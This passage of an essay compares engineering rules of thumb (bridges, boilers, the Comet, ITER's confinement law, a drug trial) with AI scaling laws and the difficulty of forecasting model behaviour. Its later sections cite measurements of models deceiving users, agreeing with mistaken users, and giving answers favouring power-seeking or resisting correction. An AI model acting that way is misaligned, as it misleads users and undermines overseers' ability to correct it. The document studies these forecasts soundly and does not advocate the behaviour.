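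Henry Petroski's column *Past and Future Failures* in American Scientist (2004) describes the failure of the Dee Bridge. Builders rarely cast iron beams longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans they bolted beams end to end and added wrought-iron ties. The Dee Bridge extended this arrangement to almost 100 feet. The government inspector disliked the design. He more or less admitted that he had passed it because so many apparently successful bridges of the kind already existed, and the bridge collapsed the next year.

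Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about thirty years apart, but they offered this more as a point for discussion than as a serious finding. Their caution was sensible, because five dates give only four intervals, and somebody chose the five from a much longer list of accidents. Petroski extended the cycle and expected a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge. None came. He then counted two footbridges, in Paris and London, that the authorities had closed because they swayed so badly. The footbridges do fit the pattern of a minor factor becoming a major one. But if swaying counts as a major failure, the thirty-year cycle is too flexible to tell us much about dates, and it is more like the Titius–Bode rule than Balmer's formula.

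For AI, the idea of a neglected factor that grows with scale is more useful than the thirty-year cycle. Wind had already destroyed suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so Moisseiff could have read about it, but a danger that appears only in very capable AI models might have no earlier record. After Tacoma, engineers could also test scale models of bridges in wind tunnels, which the United States now requires for bridges built with federal money. Engineers can use aerodynamics to convert the results to a full-size bridge. AI developers can similarly use small models to choose settings such as the learning rate for large ones, but they have no accepted way to predict dangerous behaviour like this.

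### The size of a fusion reactor

The design of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is the closest of these cases to a neural scaling law. ITER is a tokamak, a machine that holds extremely hot gas (plasma) in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Its designers needed to know how well the plasma would keep its heat. The usual measure is the energy confinement time, $\tau = W/P$, where $W$ is the heat energy in the plasma and $P$ is the power supplied to keep it hot. A plasma that stores 370 megajoules and needs 100 megawatts has a confinement time of 3.7 seconds.

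Turbulence carries much of the heat out, and physicists could not calculate it well enough. So they collected measurements from tokamaks of many sizes and fitted a power law, known as IPB98(y,2). Sips, in *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation*, gives it as

$$\tau = 0.0562\; I^{0.93} B^{0.15} P^{-0.69} n^{0.41} R^{1.97} M^{0.19} \kappa^{0.78} \varepsilon^{0.58}$$

Here $I$ is the plasma current, $B$ the magnetic field, $P$ the heating power, $n$ the density, $R$ the radius of the ring and $M$ the average mass of the fuel ions, while $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ describe the plasma's shape. Doubling the heating power alone would cut the confinement time by 38%. *Determination of the Dynamic ITER Energy Confinement Time Scalings* (2014) reports that an expert group recommended the formula for ITER's design.

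For ITER, the law predicts a confinement time of 3.7 seconds. Sips gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 28%, or roughly 2.7 to 4.7 seconds, for a machine about twice as large in each direction as the biggest existing one. He warns that the uncertainty isn't only statistical, because a single power law assumes that one kind of turbulence carries the heat, while the core and the edge of the plasma probably follow different rules. The designers partly allowed for this by giving operators a lot of flexibility in how they shape, heat and fuel the plasma.

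A formula could forecast well without having the right form. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement* describes fits from 1989 for a less efficient mode of operation and compares a power law with a formula of a different form. The two fitted the data nearly equally well, so the data could not show which was right, and they gave about the same prediction for ITER.

The exponents have since changed a good deal. Researchers refitted the law to a larger database, and *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues) describes new measurements in it from two European machines with metal walls. In one revised formula, which *VSC* (2026) uses in a program for designing reactors, the exponent for size fell from 1.97 to 1.19 and the exponent for current rose from 0.93 to 1.29. Doubling the size alone would multiply the confinement time by 3.9 under the old formula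 and by 2.3 under the revised one. If the current doubles too, the figures are 7.5 and 5.6, a proportionally smaller gap. Bigger machines usually carry bigger currents, so the old data could not separate the two effects well. The resulting error would be small in forecasts for machines of the usual kind, but could be large for a machine whose size changed while its current stayed fixed.

The forecast for ITER has held up so far, with one serious doubt. According to *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation* (2026), the updated law gives a similar baseline prediction. But ITER will have metal walls, and a fit to metal-walled machines alone gives distinctly shorter confinement times. That fit may not extrapolate reliably either, because such machines are few and span a narrow range of sizes.

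Physicists have also begun to make forecasts from theory. *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* (2024) reports simulations of the turbulence in ITER with different forms of hydrogen as fuel. The fitted law implies that the heavier forms should raise the confinement time from 2.15 seconds to between 2.4 and 2.6, but the simulations gave about 2.22. These forecasts can't be compared with measurements until ITER runs.

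AI developers also fit power laws to smaller systems and use them to justify very expensive larger ones, but their extrapolations are less well supported in some ways. Many separate teams built the tokamaks in the database over decades, and ITER is about a twofold increase in linear size, while AI developers may extrapolate over a tenfold increase in compute. A tokamak that loses heat faster than forecast produces less power, which would be an expensive disappointment, whereas an AI system could be dangerous because it turned out *more* capable than its developers predicted.

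### A flattering test and a misleading mechanism

In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in flight, killing 56 people. One had made about 1,300 pressurised flights and the other about 900. In the manufacturer's tests, a section of the cabin had lasted more than 15,000 pressure cycles before failing. Investigators then repeatedly pressurised a whole Comet in a water tank, and its cabin failed after about 3,000 cycles, counting the aircraft's earlier flights.

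The manufacturer's test section had lasted so long because engineers had already used it for a strength test, at up to twice the normal pressure. The overload stretched the metal around the windows and other openings. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal squeezed the stretched parts, which partly cancelled the pull of every later pressure cycle. The airliners in service had never been overloaded this way. A severe test can also weaken what it tests. In 1817 Timothy Bramah warned the steamboat committee that a boiler strained to 200 pounds in a test might afterwards break at 40.

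An AI developer can test one copy of a model and release another, so the test doesn't change the released version. But the Comet's problem recurs if the developer trains the model on the same sort of cases later used to test its safety. The model may then do much better on those cases than on the ones that come up in use.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a case against trusting theory over observation. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors thought it obvious that they would save lives and were already prescribing them. The trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue on a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the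 drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

The doctors had both a mechanism and a regularity to support the treatment, and both misled them. Extra heartbeats did predict deaths, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent deaths, just as moving a barometer's needle does not change the weather. A controlled experiment revealed the error without a better theory of the heart, which is close to what Rahimi and Recht were asking for in machine learning.

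An AI developer can run some controlled experiments more easily than a doctor can, by training two small models that differ in only one respect, but outcomes are harder to measure. CAST worked because deaths were unambiguous and common enough to count within a year, and nobody can run the same kind of trial on a catastrophe that has never happened.

### When the rules could be trusted

Rules of thumb worked best when each new design was a small step from one that had already worked. Engineers often misjudged the size of a step because they tended to look at only one measure. Tacoma Narrows had only the third-longest span in the world, so by length it looked like normal progress. Petroski makes a similar observation about the Tay Bridge, where no single span exceeded what engineers had built before, but the designer had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have hit it. A step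 needs to be small in everything that affects failure, and without a theory nobody knows what all those things are. Developers who change a model's size, data and training method all at once are therefore taking a larger step than they would by increasing compute alone.

Safety margins helped most where they were cheap. The witnesses in 1817 disagreed about how strong a boiler should be. Josias Jessop wanted to test it at two or three times its working pressure, Vivian at ten or twelve times, and Woolf built his to withstand fourteen to twenty times. The disagreement suggests how little they knew, but extra iron did not cost much, so they could use large margins to make up for it. The deep trusses at Tacoma were expensive, and the designers dropped them. AI developers can leave a similar margin by giving a model fewer permissions than it seems able to handle. This makes the model less useful,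 and developers have no unit for measuring how much safer it is than it needs to be.

It also mattered that engineers saw failures and survived them. George Dodd, who managed several steamboats, told the committee about a boiler that lost three rivets at sea. The leak put out the fire and hurt nobody. Other builders planned for a small failure by fixing a lead rivet low in the boiler. If the water ran down, the rivet would melt and let steam blow onto the fire. London's Millennium Bridge closed three days after it opened in 2000, and reopened in 2002 after engineers had corrected its sway. By this standard, planning a training run is a good use for rules of thumb, since a failed run shows up quickly and costs mainly money.

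A clean safety record is weaker evidence than it seems. In 1817, the American witness Seth Hunt could remember only three accidents on his country's steamboats, but not long afterwards the deaths there ran into the thousands. Warnings can also come too late. Engineers noticed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge bouncing six months before it collapsed, but they could not fix it in time.

Finally, the test had to resemble use. Taylor described a boiler with a cast-iron end that passed a water test at 100 pounds per square inch, then broke under less than 20 pounds of steam because the heat expanded the iron unevenly. The Paris footbridge passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to expose any tendency to shake, but it swayed sideways on opening day. The dancers had kept to that beat, but Petroski explains that once a footbridge like this starts to move, walkers fall into step with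 it to keep their balance, which makes it sway more.

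## Scaling laws and the prediction of training loss

AI developers can check a scaling law's forecasts much sooner than fusion physicists can check their forecasts for ITER, and researchers have already corrected the best-known scaling law twice. The way they found the mistakes is relevant to whether prediction needs a theory.

### How researchers fit a scaling law

Researchers train a series of models of different sizes with the same recipe and record the final loss of each. They then choose a formula with a few adjustable constants, and a computer searches for the values that bring the formula closest to the recorded losses. To predict the loss of a larger model, they put its size into the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, point out that most researchers treat the search for the constants as routine, even though they often have only a few dozen data points.

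The simplest formula is a power law in compute, $L = aC^{-b}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log L = \log a - b \log C$$

which is the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$. On log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a power law is therefore a straight line that anyone can extend with a ruler. Many other smooth curves also look straight over a short stretch of such a plot, so a straight line means more when it covers a wide range.

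The slope for language models is very shallow. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a pure power law find $b \approx 0.05$. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A small error in forecasting the loss also means a large error in estimating compute. If the forecast is 2% too low, the developer will need about 50% more compute than planned to reach the forecast loss.

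A pure power law implies that the loss approaches zero as the model grows. That can't be right, because no human or machine can always guess the next word. Most researchers therefore add a constant for the loss that would remain however large the model became. The predicted loss then levels off toward this constant, and only the part above it follows a power law.

### A worked example

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

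$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the third is the penalty for its limited training. Hoffmann and colleagues published the values $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

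$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

At a loss of 1.94, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in seven. Nearly nine tenths of this loss is the constant $E$, which no amount of compute would remove.

The formula is semi-empirical, like the van der Waals equation for gases. Hoffmann and colleagues justified its three terms theoretically but had to fit the constants. Results for much simpler networks suggested an exponent of one half for model size, and a standard analysis allows an exponent of at most one half for data. The fitted exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data.

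Like Boyle's law, the formula does not show where it stops working. For a fixed amount of data, it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model. In practice, a network with far more parameters than data can memorise its training text and get worse on new text.

### Two corrections

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute, some of which held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on a larger model, with the best size growing as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that, under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers scaled their models in this way. GPT-3 had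 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. First, they trained each size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the formula above to all the runs and solved for the best size. The three methods estimated that the best size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

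*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) tested its analysis against Kaplan's law by training two models with $10^{21}$ operations each. The model with 2.8 billion parameters, about the size the paper's analysis recommended, finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion, about the size Kaplan's law recommended. Chinchilla tested the analysis at a larger scale. It used about the same compute as Gopher, nearly 200 times the largest budget in the paper's second method for estimating the best model size, and it beat Gopher on most measures with a quarter of the parameters. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) also found that Chinchilla's ratio, 20 tokens per parameter, was close to the best for a different dataset.

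Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the final loss of a run planned to stop there, so shorter training looked worse than it was. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

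*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the gap to how the two studies counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table that converts each token into numbers, which makes up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. For the models listed in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's method misses 93.5% of the smallest model's parameters but only 8.4% of the largest's. The largest model has about 174 times as many parameters as the smallest, but about 2,500 times as many by Kaplan's count. This makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study at small scale using Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

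The second correction concerned Hoffmann's own constants. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the third method recommended 4.1 trillion tokens, while the first recommended 1.5 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curve in the data, which their fit exaggerated by giving more weight to the larger runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced it to an error in the fitting program. The paper recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's figures, and fitted the formula again. The program that Hoffmann's team used had stopped searching too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had also inflated the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

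The three sets of constants give these results for Chinchilla:

| | Hoffmann, as published | Hoffmann, before rounding | Besiroglu's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant $E$ | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Penalty for data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses are within 0.05 of each other, but the fits disagree about how much of the loss more data would remove, and that determines what a developer should build. For a fixed amount of compute, the loss is lowest when

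$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues, a 1% increase in parameters would lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by about 0.00028 and a 1% increase in training tokens would lower it by about 0.00046, so the model seems badly short of data. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, both reductions are about 0.00028. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that the original fit implied an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter and that theirs implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla.

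Hoffmann and colleagues also overstated their precision. They gave the size exponent from the third method as between 0.454 and 0.455, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reads the same figure more exactly and finds an interval more than forty times wider, centred on about 0.50.

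Researchers found all of these errors without a theory of learning. Larger and better-designed experiments showed that Kaplan's recommendation was wrong, and careful bookkeeping explained much of why. Other people found the bad constants by refitting old data. More training runs would not have fixed those constants, because the fitting program would still have stopped early. It helped that there were several methods that should have agreed, and that outsiders could redo the fit. Still, if a theory had independently predicted an exponent near 0.5, someone might have questioned Kaplan's 0.73 in 2020 instead of two years later.

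The first error also matters for safety. Anyone who relied on Kaplan's law would have underestimated how good a model developers could train with Gopher's compute, because the law was wrong about the best way to use compute and developers then found a better one.

### Forecasts made before the result

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI's researchers forecast GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. They fitted $L = aC^b + c$ to models trained with the same methods but at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after the run started, without using any partial results, and report that it was highly accurate.

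This extrapolation is far longer than ITER's, but outsiders can't check it properly. OpenAI announced the forecast after it had succeeded and gave the compute of the smaller models only relative to GPT-4's. Companies also have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

Researchers can address part of this problem by preregistering predictions, which means fixing them in writing before they know the outcome. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the Marin team publicly committed to a loss of 2.252 for a run of about $10^{23}$ operations. The model's final loss was lower. This was good news for the engineers, but a safety team should still count it as an error, and in the more worrying direction.

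In another test, Marin researchers trained 81 small models and forecast the losses of seven larger runs, which used up to 333 times the largest compute budget among the small models. According to *Meta Models* (2026), their forecasts were off by 0.018 on average. The plain Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same small models, was off by 0.149, about eight times as much. A general-purpose prediction program that learned to correct the formula's errors was off by 0.009, although it provides no explanation of training.

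Mlodozeniec and Frei show how much the choice of constants can matter. They took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fitted each set at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute budget, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Poor searching caused some of this difference, since the standard procedure's fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75.

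Forecasts of loss can succeed even when the fitted constants are uncertain, because the curve is so flat that quite different constants can predict similar losses. Those constants can still disagree widely about compute, so it is easier to predict the loss of a planned run than the compute needed to reach a given loss. The harder prediction matters more when a rule is written in terms of compute, as some legal thresholds are. The usual statistical error bars don't solve the problem. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, finds in simulations that they are too narrow when a forecast goes beyond the compute range of the data.

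Developers have also moved away from compute-optimal models. A small model trained for longer than is optimal costs less to run, and this often matters more than the cost of training it. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), OLMo-7B was trained on 17.5 times as many tokens as Chinchilla's rule suggests, and Llama 3 70B on more than ten times as many. Scaling laws fitted only to compute-optimal runs predict the loss of such models poorly. In the tests in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), these fits explained on average 78% of the variation in the loss of other runs with Chinchilla's formula, and 50% with Kaplan's.

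*Skaling* (2026) revises the Chinchilla formula. When both versions were fitted to an L-shaped subset of one collection of runs, the revised version had about a sixth of the original's error on the most distant forecasts. When both were fitted to the full collection, it was only slightly better. Forecasting is also difficult when the data changes, but *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* describes a way to convert the loss on one dataset into the loss on another. Its forecasts remained accurate at 20 times the largest compute budget used for the fit.

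Developers can use empirical regularities to make predictions, at least about training loss and when they keep to one training recipe. The forecasts become less reliable as the recipe changes.

### Carrying training settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law describes well-tuned runs, and a run with a badly chosen learning rate will have a higher loss than the law predicts. Developers can't search for the best settings at full size because they can usually afford only one run at that size. OpenAI gives this as the main reason it developed training methods that behave predictably across scales.

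Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the size of the random starting weights and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update. With the usual conventions, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, with more units in each layer, so a value that works well for a small model can be too high for a large one. Hoffmann and colleagues, for example, used a maximum learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for their smallest models and $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ for their largest.

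Simon and colleagues describe how theorists dealt with this. They wrote the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \times \text{width}^{c}$$

and asked which exponents $c$ would keep training from either blowing up or stalling as the width grew towards infinity. The acceptable choices lead to only two kinds of behaviour. In one, the features that the network computes internally stay frozen at their random starting values. In the other, they change as the network learns. Most tasks need features that change, so the analysis picks out the second option, which theorists call the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Under µP, the best $\eta_0$ stays nearly constant as the network gets wider, so engineers can tune it on a narrow, cheap model and use it for a wide one.

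Theory contributed much more to this method than to the scaling laws, but it is incomplete. It concerns infinitely wide networks, while real networks have widths far smaller than their dataset sizes. It does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical sizes, so engineers still rely partly on having seen it work.

Theory has also helped with a rule of thumb about batch size. With the simplest training method, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and taking half as many steps, gives nearly the same training run. Theorists later explained this rule and argued that for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each weight separately, the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.

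### Reinforcement learning and compute at answering time

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning usually predict a score instead of a loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and found that performance followed an S-shaped curve. One way to write such a curve is

$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max} - P_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{k}}$$

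where $P_0$ is the starting score, $P_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model is halfway there and $k$ the steepness of the rise. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 hours of processor time, and its score stayed close to the curve they had extrapolated.

This forecast was for a longer run of the same model, whereas OpenAI's was for a much larger model. The ceiling also rises with model size and may depend on details of the training method. Two curves with different ceilings can look almost identical before they start to level off, so an early forecast may be badly wrong about the final score. The researchers say that reinforcement learning lacks predictive methods comparable to those for pretraining.

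Researchers haven't settled on one formula for the scaling curve. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to teach next-token prediction, fits a power law plus a constant to the model's accuracy. For each level of difficulty, it fits three constants to only six points along the training run, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula.

The choice of performance measure can determine whether a scaling law appears. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes experiments with agents that learned to play two video games. Forecasts from the fitted laws were accurate for training runs with up to a hundred times more compute. They were much more accurate for Elo scores, a rating system used in chess, than for average game score. In one game, unlike in pretraining, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

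Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers, by letting it produce a longer chain of reasoning first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a proposed law:

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx f(\alpha \log C_{\text{train}} + \beta \log C_{\text{test}})$$

where $C_{\text{test}}$ is the compute used for the answer. By its account, a model with 7 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion on reasoning tasks if it produces 64 times as many tokens. If that is right, a forecast based only on training compute could greatly underestimate what users can get out of a model.

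But this law is far less stable than the one for loss. If $\beta$ is positive and $f$ is an increasing function, accuracy should always rise with more thinking, but in experiments it often doesn't. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested this by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop thinking. Accuracy fell beyond some point, and the relationship was uneven for every model and dataset tested. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models that reasoned for longer sometimes abandoned correct answers. Forcing a model to continue is artificial, and models trained to reason at length may do better. Even so, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains depend on the task and on the method used to search for and check answers. The way these laws measure resources is also in doubt. *Kinetics* (2025) points out that earlier laws for answering time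 largely ignored the movement of data in and out of memory.

### The unexplained exponents

Studies of pretraining repeatedly find an exponent of about 0.05, which suggests that it has a simple cause. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations. One traces the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary. Another relies on networks packing more features into a layer than it has units, and a third assumes that tasks consist of many parts whose importance follows a power law. The architecture and the optimiser may matter as well. The exponents do not appear to be simple fractions, so an elementary argument is unlikely to produce them. Calculating the exponents before anyone measures them would be a decisive test of any explanation. None passes it reliably yet, although Simon and colleagues see recent progress.

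Fitted constants can also mislead theorists who try to explain them. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, theorists had used Hoffmann's estimates to explain scaling laws before anyone discovered that the fitting program had stopped too early. Without a theory that derives the exponents, developers have to measure them again when they change the data, architecture or optimiser.

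## From training loss to the behaviour that safety depends on

The best forecasts in AI are of the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. The developer in the earlier example, who had trained five models and wanted to know how often a larger one would deceive users, needs to forecast a disposition, which is what a model tends to do in a given situation. Another disposition is agreeing with users who are wrong. An ability is something a model can do when a prompt asks for it. Researchers usually measure abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. Misalignment is a matter of dispositions, but a misaligned model's abilities determine how much damage it could do.

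The loss is nearly useless for detecting a rare disposition. Suppose one token in a million in the test text depends on whether the model answers honestly, and the model's probability for the honest token drops from 0.9 to 0.1. The average loss then rises by

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.1}{10^6} \approx 0.0000022$$

The Marin team's forecasts of its larger runs were off by 0.018 on average, about 8,000 times as much as the change in honesty would shift the loss. A developer could therefore forecast the loss very accurately and learn nothing about the change in honesty. Dispositions might still vary regularly with model size, but finding out requires measuring them separately.

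### Benchmark scores

Abilities are more closely related to training loss than dispositions are, and forecasts of abilities have had some success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. The evidence comes from 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and covers twelve popular benchmarks.

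Such forecasts do not seem to reach as far as forecasts of loss. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a law to models trained with less compute and used it to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the fitted models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When all of them had less, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. OpenAI reports that it forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

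Average scores over many tasks are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a study by Owen that could predict the combined score on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. Safety questions tend to be about single tasks, such as whether a model can break into a bank's software. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites findings that only a minority of scaling laws for task performance extrapolate reliably, and that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on benchmarks. Post-training can also shift scores a lot without any change in pretraining compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out, so a curve drawn against pretraining compute misses part of what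 determines the score.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the smaller models' performance curve would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major changes they had proposed.

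Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, which improves smoothly as the loss falls. If the test gives credit only when all $k$ tokens are right, and the errors are independent, then

$$\text{Accuracy} \approx p^k$$

For an answer of ten tokens, raising the per-token accuracy $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises accuracy on the whole answer from 0.1% to 11%, and raising $p$ to 0.95 gives 60%. On a test with 200 questions, the model with $p = 0.5$ would probably score zero, and its developers might conclude that it had no ability.

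Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability as models grow could come from how the ability is measured. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. Over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

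Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They found that the loss on six of their tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they noted that this did not help predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply.

Later experiments have found jumps that do not depend on the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on two knowledge tests rose sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, even on continuous scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting conditions fell into distinct clusters on an addition task, again under a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model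 sizes. It also found that intervening on a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, could bring out an ability early.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the famous cases, but not all. Michaud and others proposed a hypothesis that fits both sides' evidence. If a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly and at a different time, the average loss across them will still fall smoothly. This would explain why developers can forecast the loss and yet be surprised by a particular skill.

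For safety, a jump that comes from the scoring can matter as much as any other. An attacker who gets nine out of ten steps right still fails to break into a computer system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this point and adds that researchers may be choosing the smooth measures after seeing the jump on the natural one. Schaeffer's result helps a developer who already knows which ability to worry about and can break it into steps to measure in small models. It helps much less with an ability nobody has thought of.

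### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes a public contest that collected 11 datasets showing this. In one, explained in *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model must say whether a bet was worth taking. It first sees examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. It is then asked about a good bet that lost, and larger models were more likely to judge it by its outcome.

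Even these trends did not all last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, still larger models did better again. With a single worked example in the prompt, scores on every task either stayed flat or fell and then recovered as models grew. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) still finds inverse scaling on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in various benchmarks, across several model families. These problems were chosen because larger models did worse on them, so the size of the effect, which the paper calls very large, may partly reflect that selection. A developer who sees a bad behaviour growing or shrinking across small models should not assume the trend will continue in larger ones.

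### How much effort it takes to correct a larger model

Arguments about whether alignment gets harder as models grow have mostly relied on isolated findings. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, collects these findings and shows that they are mixed. RLHF models became harder to provoke into harmful answers as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. But within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals) was unrelated to size. Most of the comparisons covered only two to five sizes.

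Canale also measured several dispositions in the Qwen2.5 family of base models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, the share of answers that agreed with a view the user had stated rose from 61% to 96%, and the share of false answers on a truthfulness test fell from 53% to 12%. The share of risky answers to questions about seeking power or resisting correction stayed between 37% and 48%. Nobody could have predicted from the loss alone which of these shares would rise, fall or stay roughly level.

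Canale then asks how much work it takes to correct each problem. The *alignment burden* is the amount of some resource, such as training compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The proposed law is

$$B = aN^{\alpha}$$

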